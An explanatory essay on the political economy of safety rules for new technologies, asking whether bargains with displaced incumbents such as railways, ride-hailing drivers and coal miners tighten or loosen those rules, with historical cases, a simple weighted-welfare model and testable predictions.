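# Do coalitions with displaced incumbents strengthen or weaken technology safety rules?

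## Why do threatened industries ask for strict safety rules?

Safety rules such as speed limits, crew requirements and operating licences limit the harm that a technology can do to its users and to bystanders. When a technology is new, some of the pressure for such rules comes from people who fear accidents, and some from the firms and workers whose trade it would replace. Lawmakers who want the technology to spread can give the threatened trade the strict rule it asks for. They can also offer it money, a protected market, union rights or something else in return for accepting the technology.

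In the early 1930s, as trucks took freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations. Trucks that served only one station, and so did not compete with the railway, could carry 14,000 pounds. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) calls the railways' part in these rules "incontrovertible". In November 2026 Charles Allen, who chairs the transport committee of the District of Columbia's council, tried making an offer to threatened workers instead. His bill would have allowed robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver. The revised text, dated 9 November, also gave drivers for ride-hailing apps the right to organise and bargain collectively (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). The committee killed the bill on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation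 to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

Whether a bargain like Allen's would strengthen or weaken safety rules depends first on why threatened industries ask for strict ones.

### Terms, and four ways for a rule to be strict

A *displaced incumbent* is an established firm, industry or workforce that stands to lose income or work if a new technology spreads, such as the railways in 1930 or ride-hailing drivers in 2026. A *side benefit* is something other than a safety measure, such as bargaining rights, that lawmakers give a displaced incumbent in return for its support or silence. A *pro-adoption coalition* is the set of groups that together back a law allowing or speeding up use of the technology.

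The *legal default* is what applies if no new law passes. It may ban a technology or allow people to use it without special rules. Where the default is a ban, as for driverless taxis in Washington, an incumbent can protect itself by blocking every bill, and the technology's backers have to win it over or outvote it. Where the default is permission, the incumbent has to seek a new rule, and safety is the most respectable reason to give. *Preemption* means that a higher level of government bars lower levels from making or enforcing their own rules, as when a state forbids its cities to limit robotaxis. Preemption hurts an incumbent that has allies in city hall but few in the state legislature.

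*Stringency* is how demanding a safety rule is, and it has four measures. Level is how much the rule requires, such as a speed limit, a crew size or a cap on pollution. Coverage is the range of products, firms and places the rule applies to. Enforcement is officials' power to inspect, restrict and punish, and the staff and money they have to do so. Timing is when the duty starts and whether it expires.

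A rule can become stricter on one measure and weaker on another. Suppose a town lowers the speed limit outside a school from 30 miles an hour to 20 and, in the same budget, removes the speed camera. The limit is lower but enforcement is weaker, so cars may well pass the school faster than before, even though the rule looks stricter to anyone who reads only the sign.

### What an industry gains from a rule on its rival

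Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists had long treated it as the government's cure for market failures. Unlike a private firm, the state can coerce, and an industry may want four things from that power: a subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. A cash subsidy is often the least attractive, because every newcomer to the industry will claim a share. American oil refiners had import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners as much. Unlike cash, the quotas could not be diluted by new refiners.

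Safety rules fit best in the category of action against substitutes. Stigler's labour example is the building trade unions, which used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials.

His main test was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He reasoned that railways lost most to trucks on short journeys, so they would push hardest for low limits in states where the average rail haul was short. Farmers who owned trucks would push for higher limits, and the public would accept heavier trucks where the roads could bear them. All three expectations held for four-wheel trucks. By his estimates, limits were about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles of average rail haul, and about 2,600 pounds higher for each extra ten percentage points of well-surfaced road. The three factors together accounted for half of the variation between states. For six-wheel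 trucks they accounted for a quarter, and the estimate for road quality was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

So the railways' interests and the need to protect roads both seem to have shaped the same rule. But the evidence is thin. A critic writing in ProMarket notes that the regressions are very basic, with no robustness checks, and that Stigler himself claimed only a "modicum" of support for the theory.

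Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned the argument into a model and reached a milder conclusion. The regulator in the model wants the largest possible majority, M:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number in the favoured group, f is the probability that a member of that group supports the regulator, and h is the probability that anyone else opposes it. Each extra dollar for the group raises f by a little less than the one before, while each increase in the burden on everyone else raises h by a little more. The regulator stops when the next dollar would lose as many votes as it wins. Because the last increase in the burden always loses some votes, the regulator stops before the burden reaches the level that would earn the group the most money. Even a group that collects all the benefits of regulation therefore gets less than "a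 perfect broker for the group would obtain".

On this account, a railway that wants trucks off the road gets a weight limit rather than a ban, because politicians also need the votes of farmers who use trucks. In the model, a favourable rule and a cash payment are both transfers of wealth that win support. If that is right, a politician should in principle be willing to swap one for the other.

A rule can help an incumbent without driving anyone out of business. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) noted that a large firm loses money at once if it cuts prices below cost, and can only hope to recover it later. If the firm instead raises its rivals' costs, it gains immediately, because they produce less and the market price rises. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

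A large firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. Suppose a standard adds $3 to the cost of each additional unit that rivals make, the market price rises by $2, and the large firm's average cost rises by $1. The firm then earns an extra dollar on every unit it was already selling, so it has good reason to support the standard even though it must also comply.

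Salop and Scheffman wrote about a dominant, low-cost firm facing small competitors, whereas displaced incumbents often have higher costs than the newcomer. Salop and Scheffman's argument still applies because a rule written for the new technology usually adds no cost for firms using the old one. For example, a haulier who uses horses pays nothing when the law requires an extra crew member on a steam engine.

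### Bootleggers and Baptists

An incumbent that openly asked for protection from competition would get little sympathy, so it helps to have an ally who wants the same rules for a better reason. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) named this kind of alliance after two groups that supported American laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

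Yandle came to the idea through his work at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed federal regulations from 1976. He had expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many already knew it, and that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of a costly rule. He concluded that industry and labour want protection from competition and technological change, and that a carefully designed regulation can provide it while appearing to serve only a public purpose. Regulators have their own reasons to go along, because a simple rule that applies to everyone leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong, is easier to enforce and causes less trouble with legislators.

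The alliance affects both the content of a rule and its chances of passing. Baptists and bootleggers have to agree on one text, and the version that suits the bootlegger may cost more than the protection requires, which is the usual complaint about the 1977 American rule on power-station scrubbers. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a former official who had served several US administrations found the pattern in all of them, but with large differences in which moral argument won. Incumbents will argue for safety when the government of the day responds to that argument.

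Incumbents can also try to influence public opinion directly. In *The Political Economy of Controversial Technologies*, Hochman, Graff and Zilberman (2012) modelled a regulator who chooses how tightly to restrict a new product, from no restriction to a ban. The old industry, the new industry and environmental groups supply information that raises or lowers the public's goodwill towards the product. Consumers support tough rules if they have little to gain from the product and hear bad news about it from sources they trust. Large losses for a politically powerful incumbent also push the regulator towards tough rules. The paper applies the model to food irradiation and to genetically modified crops, where the incumbents are makers of farm chemicals. It does not estimate how much of Europe's strictness on modified crops came from those firms and how much from a public that had just lived through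 mad cow disease.

That gap is a general weakness of such explanations. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his own theory "crude". Almost every rule helps some business, so it is easy to find one that benefited and assume it was behind the rule.

### Who wanted the red flag?

Britain's Locomotives Act 1865, the "Red Flag Act", required a person to walk ahead of any steam engine on a public road, carrying a red flag. According to The Independent (2015), the Act followed "intense lobbying" by the railways and the operators of horse-drawn carriages. The encyclopaedia article *Locomotive Acts* presents the influence of these industries only as a claim.

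Records of the time suggest that other people were behind the 1865 Act. An Act of 1861 let the Home Secretary restrict engines to certain hours wherever local people complained of danger or nuisance. Agnew, who has written several studies of early road engines, found that from 1862 these "Banning Orders" increasingly hampered farm work. Where an order was in force, a ploughing engine could not travel by road from one field to another in daylight. The 1865 Act came out of the campaign against the orders, and engine owners such as the manufacturer Thomas Aveling took part in the dispute.

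Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows the same kinds of speakers in the House of Lords debate. Lord Kinnaird wanted the law changed because he owned two machines and his farms lay five miles apart. The Earl of Caithness said he had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats without frightening a single horse. He was the only speaker to mention railways, which he did to argue that horses got used to engines. The critics talked about safety. The Earl of Carnarvon thought the bill removed some of the most valuable safeguards in the existing law. In the Commons, according to Hansard, the Home Secretary defended his orders and pointed out that engines had caused fatal accidents. A Mr Greenwood, who tried to stop the bill at its last Commons stage, complained that roads were narrow and that engines damaged them.

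The people who visibly wanted the 1865 Act were users of the new technology, and the Act they got was stricter on one measure and looser on others. However, parliamentary debates do not record private lobbying, and rival trades had certainly been hostile before. Agnew mentions that a court found a London omnibus driver guilty in 1833 of "wantonly damaging" a steam carriage.

| Measure | 1861 Act | 1865 Act | Change |
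|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 10 mph in the country, 5 mph in towns; crew of two | 4 mph and 2 mph; crew of three, one on foot with a red flag | Stricter |
| Coverage | Special conditions for engines over 7 feet wide or 12 tons | Limit of 9 feet and 14 tons | Looser for mid-sized engines |
| Enforcement | Home Secretary could restrict hours in any district | No such power; town authorities could restrict hours | Looser in the country |
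| Timing | In force on the day it became law; no end date | In force about eight weeks after it became law; due to lapse two years later | Looser |

The lower speed limits were in the promoters' own bill. They were probably a minor concession, since a farmer moving a plough between fields had little need to go ten miles an hour. The limits later burdened the makers of faster, lighter vehicles more, and Parliament did not exempt vehicles under three tons until 1896. Some towns quickly brought back restrictions on hours. Agnew lists five that did so in 1865, including one that let engines move only between three and eight in the morning. The Act was due to expire on 1 September 1867, according to *Locomotive Acts*, but its rules were still in force when the Lords debated them in 1871.

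The lookout rule also changed as the bill went through Parliament. The bill placed the lookout at least sixty yards ahead of the engine. The Commons voted by 90 to 32 to strike out the word "less", which turned the minimum distance into a maximum. Carnarvon objected in the Lords that a man five or ten yards ahead would protect nobody. The Act restored the minimum, with the wording "not less than Sixty Yards", and added the flag.

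### When the incumbent is right

A self-interested demand for safety can still be correct. People who have worked in a trade for years know how it injures people. A taxi driver knows where passengers step out into traffic, and a railwayman knows what happens when a crew is tired. Newcomers may not have encountered these hazards, or may have reasons to keep quiet about them. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes research in which firms developing artificial intelligence know more about its possible harms than policymakers do. Policymakers struggle to get this knowledge from the firms because the firms hope to profit, and competition between them makes it harder. A displaced incumbent has the opposite incentive, since it gains by finding and publicising faults. Its evidence will be selective, but a regulator may have no better source.

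Callander also cautions that new industries soon have positions of their own to protect. Early entrants can lobby for standards that fit their own technical approach and keep later entrants out. One remedy he suggests is to keep the industry politically divided, so that firms reveal what they know as they lobby against each other. The same reasoning favours hearing from the old industry as well as the new one.

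A rule that raises a rival's costs does not always harm society. In Salop and Scheffman's analysis, a measure that raises costs and prices without increasing demand makes society worse off. If the measure also makes people want the product more, that gain must be weighed against the higher price. A rule that makes rides safer could increase demand because passengers will pay for safety.

### What accident does the rule prevent?

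The motives of a rule's backers are weak evidence of what the rule does, so it is better to examine the rule itself. A *job-protecting safety rule* is one that its backers defend on safety grounds but whose main effect is to preserve the incumbent's work or market. To identify one, it helps to ask what accident the rule prevents and by what steps, and whether lawmakers would keep it if no jobs or sales were at stake.

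The Texas and Louisiana payload limits fail on both counts. A truck with a given load causes the same road wear and needs the same distance to stop whether it serves one railway station or two, so neither road wear nor accident risk explains why one truck could carry twice as much as another. A single weight limit for all trucks in a state with poor roads would do much better on the first question. The second is hypothetical, but comparison can sometimes answer it. Stigler's figures for rail haul are in effect such a comparison. Limits were looser where the railways had less to lose, even after allowing for road quality.

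In 1865, Parliament required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of steam engines on the roads. Horses bolted at the sight of the engines, people died in road accidents, and a lookout could warn riders and stop the engine. Rivals' jobs don't seem to have depended on the rule. The case for the flag weakened as horses and engines changed. According to Hansard, a peer in 1871 called the man with the flag "a positive nuisance" who frightened horses that might otherwise have passed quietly, and an MP in 1877 thought the flag useless. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but still required a person to walk at least twenty yards ahead to help with horses. Even if a rule prevents accidents when it passes, regulators may need to check a decade later whether it still does and whether rivals' jobs depend on it.

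Many rules serve both safety and the incumbents' income, and Allen's robotaxi bill was one of them. Rogers reports that it would have let the city limit the hours of remote operators, the staff who assist driverless cars from a distance, and set how many cars each could handle. A tired or overloaded operator could respond too late when a car needs help, so those limits would make sense even in a city with no ride-hailing drivers. It is harder to tell the purpose of the bill's cap of 200 vehicles per operating company, because a small fleet limits both the damage from a software fault that every car shares and the fares that human drivers lose. If a good crash record lets a company run more cars, the cap serves safety. If no record can change the number, protecting drivers' fares is the likelier reason for it.

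## What should happen to the rule when a threatened industry is paid?

Charles Allen's robotaxi bill offered drivers bargaining rights and also limited remote operators and capped fleets. An offer like this could tighten those safety provisions, loosen them or leave them unchanged, depending on how it affects drivers' reasons for lobbying. A small model helps separate these possibilities.

In a simple model, a legislature sets one safety rule for a new technology. Each step toward a stricter rule helps the public less than the one before, and past some point further steps do harm, for instance by keeping passengers in older, more dangerous cars. The entrant, the firm selling the new technology, loses some profit with every step. The displaced incumbent loses income to the entrant, but a stricter rule reduces that loss by raising the entrant's costs. The legislature weights each group's interest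 and chooses the strictness that maximizes the weighted total.

In symbols, the legislature picks stringency, s, to maximise

a(Hs − hs²/2) + wE(B − cs) + wI(ks − L)

The weights are a for the public, wE for the entrant and wI for the incumbent. H is what the first step of strictness is worth to the public, and h is how fast that worth shrinks as s rises. With no rule at all, the entrant would earn B and the incumbent would lose L. Each step of strictness costs the entrant c and gives the incumbent k back. The total stops growing when the gains from the next step equal the losses, which happens at

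s* = H/h + (wI·k − wE·c)/(a·h)

H/h is the rule a legislature would write if it cared only about the public. The rest of the formula shows how much the incumbent raises the rule and the entrant lowers it. If a and h are 1, H is 10, c is 4, k is 2, and each industry has a weight of 1, then H/h is 10, the entrant lowers the rule by 4, and the incumbent raises it by 2, which gives a rule of 8. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a real law, so the direction in which s moves matters more than its size.

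The form of the model comes from *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (Grossman and Helpman 2000), in which a policymaker maximises a weighted sum of general welfare and the contributions that interest groups offer for particular policies. An industry's influence on the rule depends heavily on the weights. *Protection for Sale* (Goldberg and Maggi 1997) fitted that account to American trade protection in 1983 and estimated that the government valued welfare between 50 and 88 times as much as contributions. If a were 50 in the example, the rule would be 9.96, and it would still be 9.92 if the incumbent said nothing, so payments would hardly matter. But the estimate comes from trade policy, and a threatened workforce also has votes and can strike, so its weight may be much larger than a donor's.

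### Four ways to pay

Suppose taxpayers pay the incumbent unconditionally. The payment adds the same amount to the total whether the rule is strict or loose, so s stays at 8. The incumbent still gains 2 from each step of strictness, so it has as much reason to lobby as before. This result assumes that the legislature gets as much credit for the last dollar it gives the incumbent as for the first. Peltzman instead assumed that each extra dollar adds less to a favoured group's support. If the payment therefore cut the incumbent's weight from 1 to 0.5, s would fall to 7.

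Paying the incumbent cash to stay silent has a larger effect. If it stops lobbying altogether, wI falls to 0 and s falls to 6. Whether this causes more deaths depends on what the incumbent had been asking for, because losing a real precaution will cause extra accidents but losing a job-protecting safety rule may not.

Legislators can also lose help when a paid industry stops lobbying. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists mostly supply policy information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already share their aims, rather than buying votes or changing minds. A taxi drivers' union might do this for a council member who worries about passengers stepping into traffic. If the union stops and the council comes to underrate the danger, estimating H at 9 instead of 10, the rule falls to 5.

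A third kind of payment gives the incumbent a share, r, of the entrant's profit. If the legislature weighs both industries equally, the share doesn't change the rule, because a dollar counts the same whichever industry receives it. If the incumbent counts double (wI = 2), the rule is 10 without a share. With a share, each step of strictness still gives the incumbent 2 but also takes away 4r, and the rule becomes 10 − 4r. A quarter share lowers it to 9 and a half share to 8. At half, the incumbent no longer cares how strict the rule is, and with more than half it would lobby alongside the entrant for a looser one.

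The fourth payment is a benefit written as a rule, such as a requirement that every driverless vehicle have a human operator. Suppose the requirement adds 2 to a rule with a stringency of 8, for a nominal total of 10. If operators prevent accidents as well as other precautions do, the public gets protection worth 10. If they prevent none, protection stays at 8. It can even fall, because the entrant may support the bill only if the total burden stays at 8. The legislature then has to remove 2 of other precautions to add the operator requirement, and if operators prevent no accidents, the public gets protection of 6 from a rule with a nominal stringency of 8.

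### What happens if no law passes

A deal with the incumbent also changes the chance that a law passes. Suppose a bill with a rule of stringency 8 has a 0.3 chance of passing, and a deal raises the chance to 0.7 but lowers the stringency to 6. The effect on expected stringency depends on the legal default, which applies if the bill fails. In the table, a default of permission without special rules counts as 0 and a ban counts as 20.

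| Legal default | Without the deal | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| No rule (0) | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 0 = 2.4 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2 |
| Ban (20) | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 20 = 16.4 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 20 = 10.2 |

So the same deal raises expected stringency by three-quarters if the technology would otherwise go unregulated, and cuts it by more than a third if it would otherwise stay illegal. The deal leaves expected stringency unchanged at a default of 4.5, which is the 1.8 gain in the first row divided by the 0.4 rise in the chance of passage. Real defaults often lie between the extremes, since general vehicle standards and negligence suits still apply when a legislature does nothing. Anyone judging a deal has to estimate how strict those are.

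A stricter expected rule does not always benefit the public more. In the example, the public's benefit, 10s − s²/2, is 48 at a rule of 8, 42 at a rule of 6, and zero at either 0 or 20. The deal therefore raises the public's expected benefit from 14.4 to 29.4 under either default. This result assumes that a ban is no better for the public than leaving the technology unregulated. Someone who thinks the technology is dangerous under any rule would reject that assumption and would be right to prefer the ban.

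The default also affects what the bill's author can get passed. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo*, studied votes in which one side writes the proposal and the others can only accept it or keep the status quo. Suppose a committee chair who favours the entrant needs the vote of a legislator who cares only about the public's term. If the default is 6, that legislator will refuse anything looser than 6. If the default is 0, the legislator will accept almost any rule. A ban at 20 has the same effect as a default of 0, because this legislator dislikes the ban as much as having no rule, so an unpopular ban can lead to a very loose law.

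School budgets in Oregon offer a test of the mechanism. Before 1987, when voters rejected a school district's levy, the district fell back on a fixed sum that was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it kept at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal's *The twilight of the setter* found that the change sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a low fallback. Banks and Duggan's *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making*, a theoretical study, likewise found that a moderate status quo leads to moderate policies. For safety law, this suggests that a modest interim rule, passed before the bargaining starts, would limit how much a later deal can weaken safety.

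### Why the incumbent may not believe the promise

In principle, some payment would nearly always suit both industries. If B is 80 and L is 40, a rule of 20 leaves the entrant with no profit and the incumbent with no loss. Under a rule of 8, the entrant earns 48 and the incumbent loses 24, so any payment between those two figures leaves both better off than a ban would. The economist Nicholas Kaldor made the general argument in 1939, and *Buy-in for Buyouts* (Arel-Bundock and Pelc, 2023) starts from it. Yet threatened groups often refuse such offers, partly because the incumbent consents once, when the law passes, while the money usually comes later. By then the new technology is in use and the incumbent has little left to bargain with.

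*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) models this worry. A monopolist controls the political system and can pay to block a rival with better technology. It can also let the rival in and tax it, which is close to the profit share above. As an invented example, suppose the monopolist earns 20 from the old technology, could collect 30 by taxing the new one if it stays in power, values staying in power at another 10, and would spend 5 on blocking. If its power is secure either way, blocking is worth 25 and letting the rival in is worth 40, so it lets the rival in. If instead it would keep power with probability 0.9 by blocking but only 0.4 by letting the rival in, blocking is worth 24 and letting the rival in is worth 16, so it blocks.

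On this view, groups resist a technology when they have political power and expect to lose it, so income losses alone do not explain resistance. A group without power cannot stop the technology, and a group that is sure of keeping its power can tax the gains. Acemoglu and Robinson apply the idea to railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany 5,856, while the Habsburg empire had 1,357 and the Russian empire 501. Landowners stood to lose income from industry in all four places, but in Britain and Germany they expected to remain powerful and did not resist. Acemoglu and Robinson call this explanation "speculative", and four countries are too few to settle it. Their later *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002) adds that elites rarely block change when they are very secure or when political competition is strong.

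Uncertainty about who will lose makes consent harder still. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) gives an example equivalent to this one. Out of 100 voters, 60 work in a sector that a reform will shrink. The reform will benefit the 40 voters in the other sector and 20 of the 60, who will move there. Each winner gains 0.2, and each of the remaining 40 voters loses 0.2. If all the voters knew their own outcomes, the reform would pass by 60 to 40. But if nobody in the shrinking sector knows who the 20 winners will be, each of the 60 expects an average loss of about 0.067, and the reform fails by 60 to 40. A ride-hailing driver who has heard that some drivers will become remote operators is in much the same position.

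Voters can make the opposite mistake and pass a reform that turns out to hurt most of them. But they learn how they have fared and can repeal it, whereas they learn nothing from rejecting one. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this favours the status quo. The bias is not inevitable, because people who move into the new trade will vote to keep the reform. Compensation could reassure the uncertain voters, but Fernandez and Rodrik warn that it may be "time-inconsistent", because the majority has a reason to stop paying once the reform is in place. Arel-Bundock and Pelc found some support for this fear in surveys of American adults.

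Paying in advance reduces the problem. After Canada's 1988 free trade agreement with the United States, the Canadian government paid wine growers $8,100 an acre to pull out low-quality vines while it removed the growers' trade protection. Wine acreage fell from 3,456 in 1988 to 1,047 in 1989. Most of the bargain was complete within a year, so neither side had much time to back out. But legislators may object to a large cost that comes all at once. In 1985 a bipartisan proposal in the US Congress would have replaced farm supports with temporary payments to farmers, at an estimated cost of $51 billion over three years. Republicans rejected it as too expensive, and keeping the old supports then cost $25.8 billion in the first year.

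### Why incumbents ask for rules instead of money

An incumbent that distrusts promises may prefer a benefit that is hard to take away. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *Inefficient Redistribution*, note that the US Congress has to renew spending every two years, while a regulation lasts until someone repeals it. In their own theory, the form of the benefit affects the size of the group that receives it. A farmer can take a lump sum and leave farming, but has to keep farming to benefit from a guaranteed crop price. Price supports therefore keep more people in farming, and their votes help protect the supports. A law requiring human operators would do the same for a drivers' union, whereas severance pay would shrink the union and leave fewer members to defend the payments.

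Davis (2019), in *Protection as a Commitment Problem*, makes a similar argument about industries that face foreign competition. Workers who take compensation scatter into other trades, where they are hard to organise. A government can also divide the group by paying only some of them, whereas a tariff protects everyone in the industry. Davis argues that cash can still work when the state has the money, when other industries lobby against protection and make it harder to obtain, or when the threatened group expects to keep most of its influence.

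So far the preference for rules looks like a way of holding on to power. Foster and Rausser (1990), in *Price-Distorting Compensation Serving the Public Interest*, show that a distorting benefit can also be the cheapest way to buy consent. In their model, farmers can veto a new technology that will raise output and lower prices. The government does not have to win over every farmer, only enough of them to break the veto. A subsidy on output flows mainly to the farmers who will use the technology best, and who therefore need the least persuading. The best gap between the price that farmers receive and the price that consumers pay, as a fraction of the farmers' price, is

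(ρ − 1)/ε

Here ρ compares the growth in output of the pivotal farmer, whose consent decides the outcome, with that of the average farmer, and ε is how strongly total supply responds to price. If the pivotal farmer's output rises by 30 per cent, the average farmer's by 20 per cent, and ε is 0.5, farmers should receive about a fifth more than consumers pay. If all farmers adopt the technology equally well, there is no reason for the two prices to differ. An operator requirement could work like this if the jobs it created went mainly to the drivers best able to do them. Drivers who could not do the new job would get nothing, and the result applies only if the others are enough to overcome the veto.

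A legislature may also choose a rule because voters do not recognise it as a payment. Coate and Morris (1995) showed that politicians may reward interest groups in inefficient, "sneaky" ways when voters are unsure both what a policy does and whom the politician favours. The disguise works only if the policy could plausibly be useful. An operator requirement is plausibly useful because an operator sometimes prevents a crash, and a voter who sees the rule cannot tell how often. A transfer to the drivers' union, by contrast, would appear in the budget as a payment.

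### Trading votes across issues

Logrolling is when legislators vote for each other's bills so that both pass. Suppose a council has three blocs of equal size, representing people who want robotaxis, drivers, and residents who worry mainly about accidents. A robotaxi bill with a loose safety rule is worth 5 to the first bloc and −2 to each of the others, so it fails by two blocs to one. A bill giving drivers bargaining rights is worth −1, 4 and −2 to the same blocs, so it also fails. Combined, the bills are worth 4, 2 and −4, so the first two blocs pass the package.

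The robotaxi bloc needed one more bloc for a majority and could have won over the residents by tightening the safety rule. It won over the drivers with bargaining rights instead, so the rule stayed loose. In a case like this, the concession to the incumbent replaces a safety concession to another group, even if the incumbent never mentioned safety.

Trade agreements have a related flaw. Grossman and Helpman find that free trade agreements are most likely to be politically viable when they might do harm overall. Some agreements mainly divert trade, so a country buys goods from its new partner that it could get more cheaply elsewhere. These agreements please exporters and do little damage to domestic producers, while the people who pay more for the goods have no organised group to represent them in the negotiations. Accident victims are in an even weaker position, because nobody knows in advance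 who they will be.

A package can also help safety. If bargaining rights bring in votes without anyone asking for a looser rule, stringency s stays at 8 while the chance of passage rises to 0.7. Where the default is no rule, expected stringency is 5.6, compared with 4.2 for the deal that lowered the rule to 6. Trading across issues can also break a stalemate. In Banks and Duggan's model, legislators bargaining over a single issue can get stuck only when no coalition with enough votes agrees on an alternative to the status quo. Adding a second issue can give a coalition with enough votes something to share.

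In late nineteenth-century Germany, the landed aristocrats, known as Junkers, stood to lose from industrialisation. They formed the coalition of "Iron and Rye" with the industrialists and, after the 1870s, won protection for their farm produce. Acemoglu and Robinson use this episode to explain why the Junkers did not block industry. The protection was a side benefit the Junkers could trust, because they remained in a position to defend it.

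### What the model leaves out

The model's largest simplification is treating s as a single number. A real deal might add an operator requirement but cut the inspectors who would check it. The model also ends when the law passes, but agencies then write the details, and an incumbent that promised the legislature it would stay silent may still lobby the agency.

The model treats the incumbent as one body, although its owners and workers may want different things. A taxi company might accept robotaxi licences that leave its drivers with nothing. The model also covers only one bargain, while Arel-Bundock and Pelc describe the risk that paying one group encourages others to hold out against later reforms. Finally, the model assumes that the legislature knows how dangerous the technology is. Real legislatures often learn this from the people they are bargaining with, and an incumbent might exaggerate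 the danger to get a larger payment.

### Predictions that cases can test

The predictions below concern changes to a bill's text, who lobbies for it, and what happens after it passes.

1. Cash with no conditions should leave the safety provisions much as they were. If they loosen straight after the payment, the model is wrong or the payment had an unstated condition.
2. Cash for silence should loosen the provisions that the incumbent had asked for, and the incumbent's witnesses should stop appearing at hearings.
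3. An incumbent with a share of the entrant's profit should ask for less strictness as the share grows, and should eventually lobby on the entrant's side.
4. A benefit written as an operating rule should raise the level of the rule on paper. Accidents should fall only if the rule interrupts some identifiable chain of events that leads to them. Other precautions in the same bill should weaken if the entrant is near the limit of what it will accept.
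5. Where the legal default is permission, deals should usually leave safety rules stricter than they would otherwise have been. Where the default is a ban, they should leave them looser.
6. An incumbent that expects to lose its influence should hold out for money in advance or for a rule. One that expects to keep its influence should be readier to accept annual payments or a profit share.
7. After the technology spreads, legislators should cut annual payments to scattered workers more often than they repeal rules that keep the incumbent's members organised.
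8. Where the incumbent's votes take the place of votes from safety-minded legislators, the provisions those legislators wanted should drop out of the bill. Where the bill needs both groups, the provisions should survive.

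## What happened to energy and pollution rules when coal and utilities were paid?

In energy policy, the safety rules are pollution limits and targets for the share of electricity that comes from clean sources. Pollution limits protect health directly, because fumes from coal plants cause and worsen heart and lung disease. Clean-power targets do so less directly, by reducing the amount of coal that utilities burn. The displaced incumbents are miners, coal companies and the owners of ageing power stations. Lawmakers have compensated them with free pollution permits, subsidies on electricity bills, cash for closing plants, and rules that keep customers buying their coal.

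### Scrubbers for clean coal, 1977

In 1971 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited sulphur dioxide emissions from new coal-fired power stations to 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in their fuel. A utility could meet the limit by installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust gas, or by buying coal low enough in sulphur to need none. Much of that coal lay in the West, and utilities from Illinois to Louisiana began to import it. This threatened the eastern mines, whose coal was high in sulphur, and the United Mine Workers members who worked in them.

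*Beyond the New Deal* (1980), an article by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler that the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act* summarises, describes the choice Congress faced when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1976 and 1977. Congress had to decide whether to require scrubbers at every new plant and whether to lower the 1.2-pound limit. Environmentalists wanted both, but utilities and eastern coal interests together were strong enough to block that. Environmentalists and eastern coal interests both opposed keeping the limit and leaving scrubbers optional, so that was also impossible. Congress could therefore either lower the limit and let utilities choose how to meet it, or keep the old limit and require scrubbers at every new plant.

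A lower emissions limit would have led more utilities to buy western coal, so eastern producers campaigned for scrubbers. Leading environmental groups joined them. A Sierra Club spokesman complained that eastern high-sulphur coal was "having a hard time getting a market". Ackerman and Hassler called the alliance the "clean air/dirty coal coalition". The coalition settled for ambiguous wording in the Act, while House staff filled the committee report with calls to protect eastern coal.

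The EPA wrote the detailed rule in 1979. According to Joskow and Schmalensee, in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (1998), the rule kept the 1.2-pound limit and also required new plants to remove 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide their coal would produce, or 70 per cent if they then emitted less than 0.6 pounds. The miners received no money but benefited from the rule itself.

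Suppose a utility building a new plant can buy western coal that would emit 1 pound of sulfur dioxide per million Btu without a scrubber, or eastern coal that would emit 6. Under the 1971 rule, the western coal needed no scrubber. Under the 1979 rule, a scrubber has to cut emissions to 0.3 pounds for the western coal and 0.6 for the eastern. The plant is cleaner than under the old rule with either coal, but since the utility has to pay for a scrubber either way, it has much less reason to pay to ship western coal a long way by rail.

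If the rule made the air dirtier, it probably did so through plants it did not cover. Congress had exempted existing plants from the national standard in 1970, so each added cost for new plants gave utilities another reason to keep the old ones running. Joskow and Schmalensee report that by 1985, 83 per cent of sulphur dioxide from power stations came from units that did not meet even the 1971 limit. According to NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw*, Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke blame the exemption for hundreds of thousands of deaths. But the exemption is older than the coal deal, and they also blame litigation, loopholes and lenient enforcement, so the deal's share of the harm is unknown.

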